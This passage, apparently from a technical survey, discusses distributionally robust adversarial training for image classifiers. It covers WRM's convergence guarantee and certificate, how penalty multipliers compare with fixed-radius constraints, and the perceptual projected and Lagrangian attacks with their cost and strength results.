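With λ = 1, the objective becomes 0.1δ + δ², which curves upwards and has a peak at each end of the range. The gradient at δ = 0 is positive, so the search moves right and stops at δ = 0.4 with a value of 0.20. It misses the true maximum of 0.30 at δ = −0.6 because the gradient is positive everywhere on its path.

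Strong concavity also gives a stopping test. If the objective has curvature of at most −m everywhere, and its gradient at the current point has length G, the value there is at most G²/(2m) below the maximum. A very small gradient therefore means that the value is close to the global maximum. Projected gradient ascent on a loss with many peaks has no comparable test.

The argument depends on the norm. Sinha and colleagues point out that a squared L∞ penalty does not add curvature in all directions. If the largest entry of δ is 0.1, every other entry can grow to 0.1 without increasing the penalty. For this norm they propose a heuristic that lacks the guarantee. It alternates a gradient step on the loss with a correction for the penalty, which they compute by sorting the entries of δ. The correction caps every entry at a common level, much like the clip in L∞ projected ascent, except that λ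 and the current perturbation determine the level at each step.

### Convergence of the weights

A unique maximum also helps the outer problem because it rules out ties between perturbations. Danskin's theorem then gives the gradient of the surrogate, and this gradient changes smoothly with the weights. An approximate search is good enough. If it ends at a point whose value is τ below the maximum, and the curvature is at most −m, the squared distance from that point to the true maximiser is at most 2τ/m, which limits the error in the weight gradient.

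In an extended version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues turn this into a bound for L2 costs with curvature of at least 1. For λ > β and enough training steps T,

the average expected ‖∇F‖² over T steps ≤ 4σ√(SΔ/T) + 4M²τ/(λ − β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- F is the average surrogate, and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the weights.
- σ² bounds the variance of the gradient computed from one example.
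- S bounds how fast ∇F changes with the weights.
- Δ bounds how far F can fall from its starting value.
- M bounds how fast the weight gradient of the loss changes with the image.
- τ is the error allowed in each inner search.

The square-root term halves when training runs four times as long, which is the same rate as for ordinary training on a smooth, non-convex loss. The term with τ does not shrink with longer training, so the precision of the inner search limits the final accuracy. Both terms can grow without limit as λ approaches β from above, because S also contains a division by λ − β.

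The theorem guarantees weights at which ∇F is small on average. These weights need not be optimal, but ordinary training of deep networks does not guarantee optimal weights either. The result is still stronger than the purely empirical evidence for projected gradient ascent.

### ReLU networks and the choice of ELU

No multiplier gives this guarantee for a ReLU network, because the network's gradient is discontinuous and β is infinite. Suppose the loss is flat up to a distance k from the image and then rises with slope 1. The penalised objective has a peak at δ = 0 and, if k is less than 1/(2λ), a second at δ = 1/(2λ). If k is less than 1/(4λ), the second peak is higher, but gradient ascent from the original image never moves because the gradient there is zero. A larger λ brings the second peak closer, but the same problem occurs if k is less than the new value of 1/(4λ).

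Sinha and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, building on work by Katz and colleagues. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. A ReLU network with suitable weights can encode any such list, so that its loss exceeds a given level only if a satisfying assignment exists. A fast method of finding the worst perturbation would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

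The lemma covers perturbations with a separate lower and upper limit on each input value, as in an L∞ ball. It shows that hard weights exist, but ordinary training may never produce them.

Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations, such as sigmoids or the exponential linear unit (ELU), to get a finite β. The standard ELU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces a negative value v with exp(v) − 1. Its slope is 1 for positive values and exp(v) for negative ones, so it has no jump at zero.

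In a network built from ELUs, β still depends on the weights, and a large β requires a large λ. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the condition approximately by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each training image. If its largest eigenvalue is below 2λ, the penalised objective with cost ‖δ‖² curves downwards at that image, although the curvature could differ a short distance away.

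### The certificate

The duality theorem also gives an upper bound on the damage an adversary can do. For any set of test images and any λ and ρ,

the worst average loss within budget ρ ≤ λρ + the average of φ over the test images

If the inner problem is strongly concave, the trainer can compute the right-hand side almost exactly, which gives a certificate. A search that stops at a local maximum below the global one would underestimate φ and invalidate the bound, so certifying the whole test set requires reliably finding the global maximum for every image.

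For the training set, the bound is exact at ρ = ρ̂, the average cost of the perturbations. The surrogate for each image is its perturbed loss minus λ times its cost, so adding λρ̂ to the average surrogate gives the average loss of the perturbed images. The adversary can attain this loss because these images form a distribution that it may choose. For other values of ρ, the bound is still valid but usually looser.

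The certificate applies to the average loss over the distribution. With squared distance and ρ = 0.01, the adversary may leave 99% of the images unchanged and move the other 1% by a distance of 1 each. The certified average loss can be low even if the model fails on all of those few images, and it does not identify which images are safe.

The certificate gives a rough upper bound on the error rate. If a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10% of the images can be wrong under any permitted shift, including every attack that moves each image by at most √ρ. The bound is often pessimistic because some of the average loss comes from images that the model classifies correctly.

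Extending the certificate from a sample to the whole population adds a sampling-error term that grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical use. The bound for a given test set has no such term. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, 2025) claims tighter certificates than existing methods.

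### Tests on synthetic data and MNIST

Sinha and colleagues began with points in a plane, labelled by their distance from the origin. They removed the points near the boundary to leave a wide gap between the classes, and trained a very small network with λ = 2. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap. WRM moved the boundary farther out than ordinary or single-step adversarial training. The boundary was also nearly symmetric with ELU activations, for which the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data, but it was still lopsided with ReLU.

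"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" trains a convolutional network with ELU activations on MNIST in five ways: ordinary training, a single gradient step, repeated gradient steps, projected gradient ascent and WRM. The three iterative methods each take 15 inner steps, and all the adversarial methods use the L2 norm. For WRM, the paper sets λ to 0.04 times the average L2 length of an image, or about 0.37. It chooses the radius ε of the other adversarial methods so that ε² equals ρ̂, the average squared length of WRM's perturbations.

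At this λ, the inner problem was strongly concave, as the guarantee requires, for 98% of the training data. All five models classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly. Under projected gradient attacks of increasing size, every adversarial method did better than ordinary training, and WRM made the fewest errors overall. This was true for both L2 and L∞ attacks, although WRM used an L2 cost in training. The certificate, plotted without its statistical error term, held on the test images and was almost exact near ρ̂.

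An adversary with a fixed multiplier moved the test images by average squared distances that differed by orders of magnitude between models and were smallest for WRM. At the maximum, δ = ∇L/(2λ), so short distances mean small input gradients. When the multiplier was lowered until each model misclassified an image, WRM's mistakes looked reasonable to a human more consistently than those of the other models, because the altered digit had begun to resemble the predicted one.

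These are favourable results on an easy dataset. The attacks took only 15 steps, far fewer than the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, and AutoAttack did not exist yet. Very small gradients can also cause an attack to miss adversarial examples, so the large gap in gradient size is weaker evidence than the error rates.

Training with WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. Based on the number of passes, 15 inner steps would be expected to take up to 16 times as long as ordinary training.

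### Larger budgets and L∞ attacks

Halving λ to 0.02 times the average image length meant that the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data. It also made the differences between the L2-trained models less clear. In a separate test of several WRM models against the same fixed-multiplier adversary, lowering the training λ gave diminishing gains in robustness.

They then compared WRM with models trained on L∞ perturbations. With a small training budget, WRM matched those models. With a larger budget, it did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse against large attacks, most clearly in L∞. They saw similar trends when they trained WRM with the L∞ heuristic.

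The matching rule, which sets the radius of the other methods to the average L∞ size of WRM's perturbations, may explain part of the L∞ result for standard WRM. An L2 adversary concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, so its largest change is big compared with the perturbation's L2 length. A change of 0.5 to one MNIST pixel has length 0.5 in both norms, but an L∞ adversary with a radius of 0.5 can make that change to all 784 pixels, which gives an L2 length of up to 14. The competing models therefore trained against a much larger set of perturbations, which would help them against large L∞ attacks and could also hurt them on clean images.

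### Beyond image classification

Sinha and colleagues also applied the penalised search to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their program learned to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps. During learning, they altered the next state to make it less favourable and penalised the size of the change. They then tested the learned controller with different physical parameters, running 1,000 trials for each.

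| Environment | Ordinary training, mean steps | Robust training, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both controllers reached the full 400 steps in three easier environments. The robust controller also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the altered states made it explore more.

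The gains are large, and no attacker chose the changes in mass, length and gravity by following gradients. But the controller used a table of discrete states instead of a neural network, so the experiment is not evidence about the inner maximisation in deep learning. Sinha and colleagues also made no comparison with projected gradient ascent, because they could not define a matching radius when the distribution of states changes with the controller's behaviour.

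### How much robustness the guarantee allows

The single-peak condition limits how far the adversary can move an image. Let G be the length of the input gradient at the worst perturbation. With cost ‖δ‖², the distance moved is G/(2λ), and the guarantee requires 2λ > β, so

‖δ‖ < G/β

Over such a short distance, the gradient changes by less than its own length G. The guarantee therefore covers a neighbourhood in which the loss is somewhat linear, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the curvature gets sharper. Larger perturbations require a lower λ, and below the threshold the search may stop at a local maximum lower than the global one, as projected gradient ascent may.

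Smooth activations make β finite, and training may reduce it further by flattening the loss, but neither lets the trainer choose a particular radius and keep the proof. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. For larger budgets, they call their method a heuristic like the others and leave the efficient training of certifiably secure models as an open problem.

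## When a radius and a multiplier give the same perturbation

For one image and a linear loss, the penalised form with a suitable λ gives exactly the same perturbation as the constrained form with a chosen radius ε. But one λ rarely matches one ε across many images, and for some losses no λ gives the constrained solution. Researchers still often treat the two forms as two ways of writing the same problem. In *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization*, Sun, Sinha and Zhang (2023) replace the hard limit with a penalty and call the result "simply a Lagrange relaxation" of the original. Sinha and colleagues describe the fixed-radius objective as a constrained version of their penalty problem.

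### Matching the two on a linear loss

Suppose the loss near an image rises by g · δ, where the gradient g stays fixed. An adversary who pays a squared L2 penalty then stops, as in the earlier straight-line example, at

δ = g / (2λ)

An adversary with radius ε moves the full distance in the direction of the gradient, to δ = εg/‖g‖. Both perturbations point the same way, and their lengths agree when

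λ = ‖g‖ / (2ε)

For ‖g‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the matching multiplier is λ = 1. Suppose training then flattens the loss until the gradient at the same image has length 0.2. The radius still gives a perturbation of length 0.5, but λ = 1 now gives one of length 0.1. The trainer would have to lower λ to 0.2 to make the two perturbations equal again.

The two forms must also use the same norm. A squared L∞ penalty changes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by ‖g‖₁/(2λ), so it matches an L∞ radius when λ = ‖g‖₁/(2ε). A squared L2 penalty gives a perturbation proportional to g, so no λ reproduces the L∞ perturbation unless all the entries of g have the same absolute value.

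### How much the matching multiplier varies

The formula matches λ to ε for one image and one set of weights. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) estimated how fast the worst-case loss rises with the radius at individual CIFAR-10 images. On a linear loss with the L2 norm, this rate is ‖g‖. The rate averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.87) for a network trained with projected ascent under L2, and 0.63 (standard deviation 0.54) for an L∞-trained network. When all images share the same radius, the matching λ is proportional to this rate, so its standard deviation across images is about as large as its mean.

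They also plotted the length of each perturbation against the model's confidence in the correct class. Projected ascent gave nearly constant lengths. Their penalised attack gave long perturbations to images that the model classified correctly with high confidence, and almost none to images that it confidently misclassified. This pattern depends on the loss function, which was a margin loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. With cross-entropy, a fixed λ would tend to produce the opposite pattern near the original image, because the gradient with respect to the scores is smallest when the model is confidently right.

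A trainer can still match the two forms on average. Sinha and colleagues did this by using WRM's perturbations to set the radius for the competing methods. Finding a multiplier to match a given radius takes trial and error.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this problem for penalties in deep learning generally. In one example, the goal is a network that keeps half its weights, and finding a penalty coefficient that comes within one percentage point of this takes seven full training runs.

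### One budget across the data

A fixed multiplier gives the adversary the same advantage over equal radii as a shared budget does. Take two images whose losses are linear, with gradient norms of 1 and 4, and set λ = 2. The perturbations have lengths 0.25 and 1, so their root-mean-square length is about 0.729. An adversary with that radius for both images does less damage:

| Gradient norm | Length with λ = 2 | Rise in loss | Length with equal radii | Rise in loss |
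|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.729 | 2.915 |
| Total | – | 4.25 | – | 3.64 |

At length r, a small increase in squared length raises the adversary's loss by ‖g‖/(2r) per unit. With λ = 2, this rate is 2 for both images, so the adversary would gain nothing by shifting squared length from one to the other. With equal radii, the rate is 0.69 for the flatter image and 2.74 for the steeper one. The adversary would gain by perturbing the flatter image less and the steeper one more, but a fixed radius does not allow this.

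*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that in a worst-case problem with a shared budget, only the common limit couples the data points. The multiplier replaces that limit by penalising distance at the same rate for every image.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, place the shared budget and the fixed radius in one family. Their adversary has a limit on the average of distance raised to a power p. For small budgets and p greater than 1, their result makes the length of each perturbation proportional to

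‖g‖^(1/(p − 1))

The steeper image in the example moves four times as far as the flatter one when p = 2, but only about 1.6 times as far when p = 4, and the ratio approaches 1 as p grows. At p = ∞ every image has the same limit on how far it can move, so the problem becomes the fixed-radius one that Mądry and colleagues solve.

Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage of a finite p to differences in how far images are from the decision boundary. The attacker can make small changes to images near the boundary and leave more of the budget for images farther away. Cross-entropy can reduce this advantage because it can keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attacker may use budget on images that need no further change. Bai and colleagues found that their shared-budget attacks worked better with a loss that is zero for misclassified images than with cross-entropy. They proposed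 training methods based on the same analysis but did not test them.

### Perturbations that no multiplier produces

Every solution of the penalised problem also solves a constrained problem whose radius is the distance of that solution. Suppose δ* maximises the loss minus λ times the distance. Any perturbation that goes no farther than δ* has a penalty that is no larger. If it had a higher loss, its penalised objective would also be higher, which contradicts the assumption. The loss does not have to be concave for this argument to hold, but δ* must be a global maximum. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) proves the same one-way implication for a different application.

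The reverse can fail. Suppose an adversary can choose between only three perturbations:

| Cost | Loss | Loss minus λ × cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 − λ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 2λ |

With a cost limit of 1, the best choice is the middle perturbation, which has a loss of 0.3. In the penalised problem, it does better than leaving the input unchanged only if λ is below 0.3, and better than the perturbation at cost 2 only if λ is above 0.7, so no multiplier selects it.

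A trainer might try to reach the limit by lowering λ gradually. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves that lowering λ never shortens the distance the adversary moves. But the distance can jump, as it does here from 0 to 2 when λ drops below 0.5.

The multiplier still gives an upper bound on the constrained maximum. For a cost limit of 1, the bound is λ plus the penalised maximum, which is the largest of λ, 0.3 and 1 − λ. The lowest bound is 0.5, at λ = 0.5. The duality gap, which is the difference between this bound and the constrained maximum, is 0.2.

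On a graph of loss against cost, a straight line from the perturbation at cost 0 to the one at cost 2 has a height of 0.5 at cost 1, and the middle perturbation lies below it. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a fixed penalty can reach only points on the convex envelope of such a trade-off curve, so it cannot reach the middle perturbation. They also prove that if the problem is convex, which for an adversary means a concave loss and a convex cost, the right multiplier recovers the constrained solution.

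Their smooth counterexample is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. For ε = 0.6, the solution has cos x = 0.8 and a Lagrange multiplier of 0.75. With that multiplier, the Lagrangian relaxation minimises cos x + 0.75 sin x, up to a constant. This sum is 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2, but it reaches its highest value in the range, 1.25, at the constrained solution. An adversary faces a similar problem if the loss is flat near the image and then rises, as it can in a ReLU network.

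An adversary who controls the whole data distribution can close the gap. In the example with three perturbations, this adversary moves half of the image's probability to the perturbation with cost 2 and leaves the other half in place. The average cost is then 1 and the average loss is 0.5, which equals the bound. An ordinary attacker must choose a single perturbation for each image, but with two identical images it can get the same averages by perturbing one and leaving the other unchanged.

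According to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, the worst-case distribution for a finite dataset, if one exists, needs to split at most one data point and can move all the others whole. In a training set of 50,000 images, one split image hardly affects the average. The gap therefore nearly disappears when the adversary shares one budget across all images, but it can remain on every image when each image has its own fixed radius.

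Penalising only the cost above 1 also avoids the gap. The three penalised values become 0, 0.3 and 1 − λ, so the middle perturbation has the highest value for every λ above 0.7. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism.

Another option is to change the multiplier during the search. On the cosine problem, this reached the constrained solution as long as the multiplier updates were damped enough. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) combines multiplier updates with a penalty that grows when the constraint is violated, and warns that basic Lagrangian optimisation may be unstable for non-convex problems. Both remedies need the radius as an input, so they are methods for solving the constrained problem.

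### Squared and unsquared penalties

The match on a linear loss also depends on squaring the distance. With the penalty λ‖δ‖, an adversary who moves a distance r along the gradient gets

(‖g‖ − λ) · r

The adversary therefore leaves the input unchanged if λ is above ‖g‖ and moves it without limit if λ is below ‖g‖. At λ = ‖g‖, every distance gives the same penalised objective. For a radius of ε, this multiplier gives a bound of ‖g‖ε, which equals the constrained maximum. So there is no duality gap, but the multiplier does not determine the perturbation.

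A squared penalty works because its slope, 2λr, starts at zero and increases with the distance r, so it equals ‖g‖ at exactly one distance. More generally, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* defines a growth rate for the loss relative to the cost at large distances, and shows that the penalised problem has no finite maximum if λ is below that rate. For a linear loss, the rate is ‖g‖ when the cost is plain distance and zero when it is squared distance. In the example with gradient norms of 1 and 4, an unsquared penalty with λ = 2 would leave the image with norm 1 unchanged and push the other to its pixel limits.

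Azizmalayeri and Rohban train with an unsquared L2 penalty. This can give a perturbation of moderate size if the loss levels off, because the adversary stops where the slope of the loss has fallen to λ. Their search also limits the distance. It takes five steps and divides the gradient by its largest entry each time, so no pixel value moves by more than the step size in any one step. With their default settings, the step size shrinks from α to about 0.16α while λ rises from 10% to 63% of its nominal value. Together the five steps can move a pixel value by at most 2.44α from its random start, so the size of the perturbation depends on the schedule as well as on λ.

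### Multipliers in the outer problem

Other adversarial training methods have multipliers that do not put a price on distance. TRADES, as Bai and colleagues write it, minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

where f(x) is the model's output for the image x. The search looks for a perturbation that changes this output as much as possible, and β determines how much the change counts in training. For given weights, doubling β doubles the height of every peak in the search but leaves the best perturbation where it was. It can change later perturbations only by changing the weights.

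A trainer can also minimise the adversarial loss subject to a limit on the average clean loss. Lagrangian relaxation replaces that limit with a multiplier ν on the clean loss, and the trainer can raise ν whenever the clean loss exceeds the limit. The adversary still searches a fixed set of perturbations.

| Multiplier | What it multiplies | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | The distance from the original image | Shorter perturbations |
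| β | The change in output under attack | Weights that favour robustness |
| ν | The average clean loss | Weights that favour clean accuracy |

### When an analysis can replace projection with a penalty

Sun and colleagues use the penalised form to study mathematically how the learning rate and batch size in projected training affect robustness on new data. In their proof, the adversary starts at δ = 0 and takes K steps of size α, without projection, on the loss minus λR(δ), where λ is the multiplier and R is the penalty. Keeping only the terms proportional to α, they find that the perturbation is Kα times the loss gradient, so it does not depend on λ.

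This step requires a penalty whose gradient is zero at δ = 0, so it is correct for a squared penalty. After the first move, δ is roughly proportional to α, and so is the gradient of ‖δ‖². Multiplying by the step size gives a term proportional to α², which the approximation drops. However, Sun and colleagues name the unsquared norm as their penalty. Under L2, its gradient has length 1 however small δ is, so its effect is proportional to α and should stay in the formula.

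With such a penalty, the approximation describes both methods as long as the perturbation stays well inside the radius. There the projection does nothing and the penalty hardly matters, so both methods reduce to ordinary gradient ascent. But perturbations in practical training often go farther. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, so a perturbation starting from the original image could reach the edge in four steps.

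Sun and colleagues report experiments that support their prediction about the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3 increased one network's accuracy under a 10-step attack from 44.1% to 50.0%. This comparison does not test whether the penalty was a good substitute for projection.

The penalised form is safer to use for upper bounds, which hold for every λ ≥ 0, whether or not λ matches the radius. An analysis that depends on the perturbation itself must show that a matching λ exists and choose it for the given image and weights. The convergence theorem for WRM assumes that λ stays fixed throughout training, so it does not carry over to training with a fixed radius, where the matching λ differs between images and changes with the weights.

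## Constraints that are hard to project onto

Projection takes very little computation for L∞ and L2 balls because a formula gives the nearest permitted image. Most other constraints have no such formula, so every step that leaves the allowed set requires solving a new optimisation problem to project back onto it. Lagrangian relaxation requires only the distance from the original image and the gradient of that distance. Standard software can compute both for any distance written as a differentiable program, including one that uses a neural network.

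*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) presents a projected attack and a Lagrangian attack for the same constraint, which is hard to project onto. Its results give the most direct comparison of the two approaches in this setting.

### A distance measured inside a network

The LPIPS distance is meant to match what people see better than L2, which disagrees with human vision about blurring and small shifts. To compute it, one runs both images through a trained network and records the activations, which are the outputs of its internal layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a short list of numbers. After rescaling every such list to length 1 and dividing by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, one joins them all into a single long list φ(x). The distance between two images is then

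d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The network that measures distance can be the one under attack, which makes the attack "self-bounded", or a separate one. For most of their tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier. They showed online workers pairs of original and altered images, each image for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across the attacks they tried, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of workers who noticed a difference.

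The limit d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε defines an L2 ball in the space of activations. Because φ is nonlinear, the corresponding set of images can have a complicated shape. The average of two permitted images may lie outside the set, and an image outside the set may have several nearest points in it.

### Perceptual PGD

The projected attack, Perceptual PGD, repeats the usual two operations of an uphill step and a move back into the set. Both are harder with LPIPS. For a short step v, the change in the activations is about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every entry of φ with respect to every pixel value. The best step of LPIPS length η therefore solves

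maximise g · v subject to ‖Jv‖₂ ≤ η

where g is the gradient of the loss. The solution is

v = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂

If the activations were simply the pixels, J would be the identity and this would be the ordinary L2 step.

Take two pixels with g = (3, −1), and suppose that LPIPS is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a step of about (0.024, −0.071), which raises the loss by 0.141. A step along the gradient, scaled to the same LPIPS length, is about (0.033, −0.011) and raises the loss by 0.110. The better step mostly changes the second pixel because LPIPS is less sensitive to it, even though the loss is too.

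Computing the formula directly is impractical because JᵀJ is so large. It has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, for a CIFAR-10 image, and more than 22 billion entries for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve JᵀJv = g approximately by the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of the form JᵀJp for particular vectors p. One forward pass on a slightly shifted image gives Jp, and one backward pass then multiplies it by Jᵀ. They stop after 5 iterations, although an exact solution could take as many iterations as there are pixel values.

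If the step ends outside the limit, the attack has to bring the image back. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- Newton's method moves the image in the direction that reduces the LPIPS distance fastest, by the amount that a linear approximation says is enough, plus a small margin. It usually needs 2 or 3 such moves, each with a forward and a backward pass.
- Bisection shrinks the whole perturbation towards the original image. It repeatedly halves an interval of possible scaling factors, and after 10 halvings it has located the boundary to within about a thousandth of the perturbation's length. It needs only forward passes.

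For a plain L2 limit, bisection and Newton's method would both reproduce the familiar rescaling, apart from the margin and the rounding. With LPIPS they give different images, and neither is guaranteed to find the nearest permitted one. Bisection reduces every pixel change by the same proportion, whereas Newton's method mainly undoes the changes that the LPIPS network is most sensitive to.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

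The Lagrangian attack replaces the limit with a penalty that starts only at the radius:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε)

The loss L is a margin loss, the highest score for an incorrect class minus the score for the correct class. Unlike WRM's penalty, the penalty here is zero inside the radius, so a large enough λ can lead to the constrained solution even where a penalty on all distance would miss it.

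How large λ must be depends on the image. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of LPIPS distance. Beyond the radius, the objective then rises by 2 − λ per unit. With λ = 1 the search keeps moving away, while with λ = 10 it turns back at the radius. Any λ above 2 puts the maximum exactly at ε, so the attacker only needs to find a value that is big enough. The attack looks for one as follows:

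1. Add a little random noise to the image and set λ = 0.01.
2. Take a fixed number of steps up the gradient of the penalised objective. Scale each step to a chosen LPIPS length, which shrinks from about ε to ε/10 over the round.
3. If the image is now outside the radius, multiply λ by 10.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds, so that λ can go from 0.01 up to 100. Each round continues from the image where the last one ended.
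5. If the final image is still outside the radius, project it by one of the two methods above.

The attack therefore projects at most once, as a safeguard. It also avoids the conjugate gradient calculation. Each step follows the plain gradient, and one extra forward pass is used to work out how far to move for the desired LPIPS length. In the two-pixel example, this is the step that raises the loss by 0.110. The shrinking step length matters because the gradient of the penalty appears abruptly at the radius, and long steps would keep crossing it back and forth.

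### Fast-LPA

Fast-LPA is a version for use in training that requires less computation. It omits the final projection and makes a single run in which λ rises exponentially from about 1 to 10, so the penalty for going outside the radius is small in the early steps and grows in the later ones.

Nothing guarantees that Fast-LPA's iterates return to within the distance limit ε once they leave it. With 10 steps, the planned step lengths in LPIPS distance add up to about 3.5ε, and if the loss on an image rises by more than 10 per unit of distance, nothing pushes the search back. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this for training but consider Fast-LPA unusable for evaluation, where an attack must respect the stated limit.

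The excess has a measurable effect. They judged the results similar when they trained one network with a final projection at ε = 0.5 and another without it at ε = 0.4. The nominal radius of Fast-LPA therefore understates the size of the training perturbations, and a trainer who wants a particular radius has to allow for this.

### Counting passes for each attack

Laidlaw and colleagues give formulas for the number of passes each attack takes. The table shows the counts from these formulas for a self-bounded attack with 10 steps, 5 conjugate gradient iterations, 5 values of λ and 10 bisections per projection.

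| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes, by the published formula | Backward passes, adding up the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 190 | 180 | 70 |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 112 | 62 | 50 |
| Fast-LPA | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Ordinary PGD | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The published totals of backward passes for the three perceptual attacks are higher than the totals implied by the operations described in the same appendix. For the two attacks that project, most of the excess comes from counting backward passes for the bisections, which don't use gradients. Perceptual PGD requires the most backward passes on either count.

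Projection accounts for less than half of the extra computation that Perceptual PGD needs compared with the Lagrangian attack. Counted by component, each step of Perceptual PGD takes 26 passes, including 11 for projection by bisection and 12 for finding the best direction, while a step of the Lagrangian attack takes 3. An attacker could keep the projection but use the plain gradient direction, as the Lagrangian attack does, which would reduce the total to 14 passes per step. Laidlaw and colleagues report no test of this combination.

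Using a separate network for LPIPS requires more computation because the attack can no longer share passes between the loss and the distance. According to the published formula, Fast-LPA then needs 31 forward and 21 backward passes, although passes through the two networks may take different amounts of time.

### Strength at a fixed radius

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two attacks on a network trained with Fast-LPA on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They set the radius to 0.5 for AlexNet distances and 0.25 for self-bounded attacks, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

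| Network that measures distance | Projection | Accuracy under Perceptual PGD | Accuracy under the Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Newton | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| AlexNet | Bisection | 45.2% | 4.2% |
| The attacked network | Newton | 49.7% | 53.8% |
| The attacked network | Bisection | 43.3% | 39.6% |

With AlexNet distances, the Lagrangian attack is far stronger than Perceptual PGD under either projection. In the self-bounded case, the two attacks are within about 4 points of each other, with Perceptual PGD stronger under Newton's method and the Lagrangian attack stronger under bisection.

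Changing the projection alone moved the accuracy under Perceptual PGD by 16.5 points in one case, and under the self-bounded Lagrangian attack by 14.2 points, although that attack projects at most once per image. Results for a hard constraint therefore depend heavily on how the attacker approximates the projection. (The appendix describes each of the two projections as the one used throughout the paper, but the headline figure of 2.4% comes from Newton's method.)

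The Lagrangian attack also took more gradient steps. Both attacks used 40 steps per run in these tests, so its five rounds took 200 steps, yet it needed fewer passes in total. The result supports relaxation as the better use of computation for this limit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing projection with a penalty.

### Visibility at the same radius

In the study with online workers, more people noticed the perturbations from the Lagrangian attack at the same AlexNet radius, which further complicates the comparison. The success rates below are for attacks on a network trained to resist LPIPS perturbations.

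| Radius | Perceptual PGD: noticed | Perceptual PGD: success | Lagrangian attack: noticed | Lagrangian attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100.0% |

Workers also marked 4.1% of identical pairs as different, so the lowest figures are close to the background rate.

At a radius of 0.5, the Lagrangian attack's success rate is 30 points higher than Perceptual PGD's, but workers noticed its changes three times as often. It is fairer to compare the Lagrangian attack at 0.5 with Perceptual PGD at 1, since workers noticed their changes about equally often. The Lagrangian attack's success rate is then less than 7 points higher, so much of its advantage at a fixed radius came with more visible changes.

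Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference in visibility. Perceptual PGD may stop short of the limit more often, especially if its projection overshoots. Alternatively, a stronger search may find changes that people see but the AlexNet distance understates. In that case the weakness would be in the distance, and a better projected attack would find the same changes.

### Searching for a multiplier

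The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack tries at most five multipliers, each ten times the last. It adapts an idea from an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For this problem, the natural constraint is that the model must be wrong, and the distance is the quantity to minimise:

minimise d(x, x + δ) + μ · (a loss that is low when the model is wrong)

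The weight μ multiplies the loss, so a larger μ allows a longer perturbation, and 1/μ corresponds to λ. The model's answer stays correct if μ is too small, and the perturbation is longer than necessary if μ is too large.

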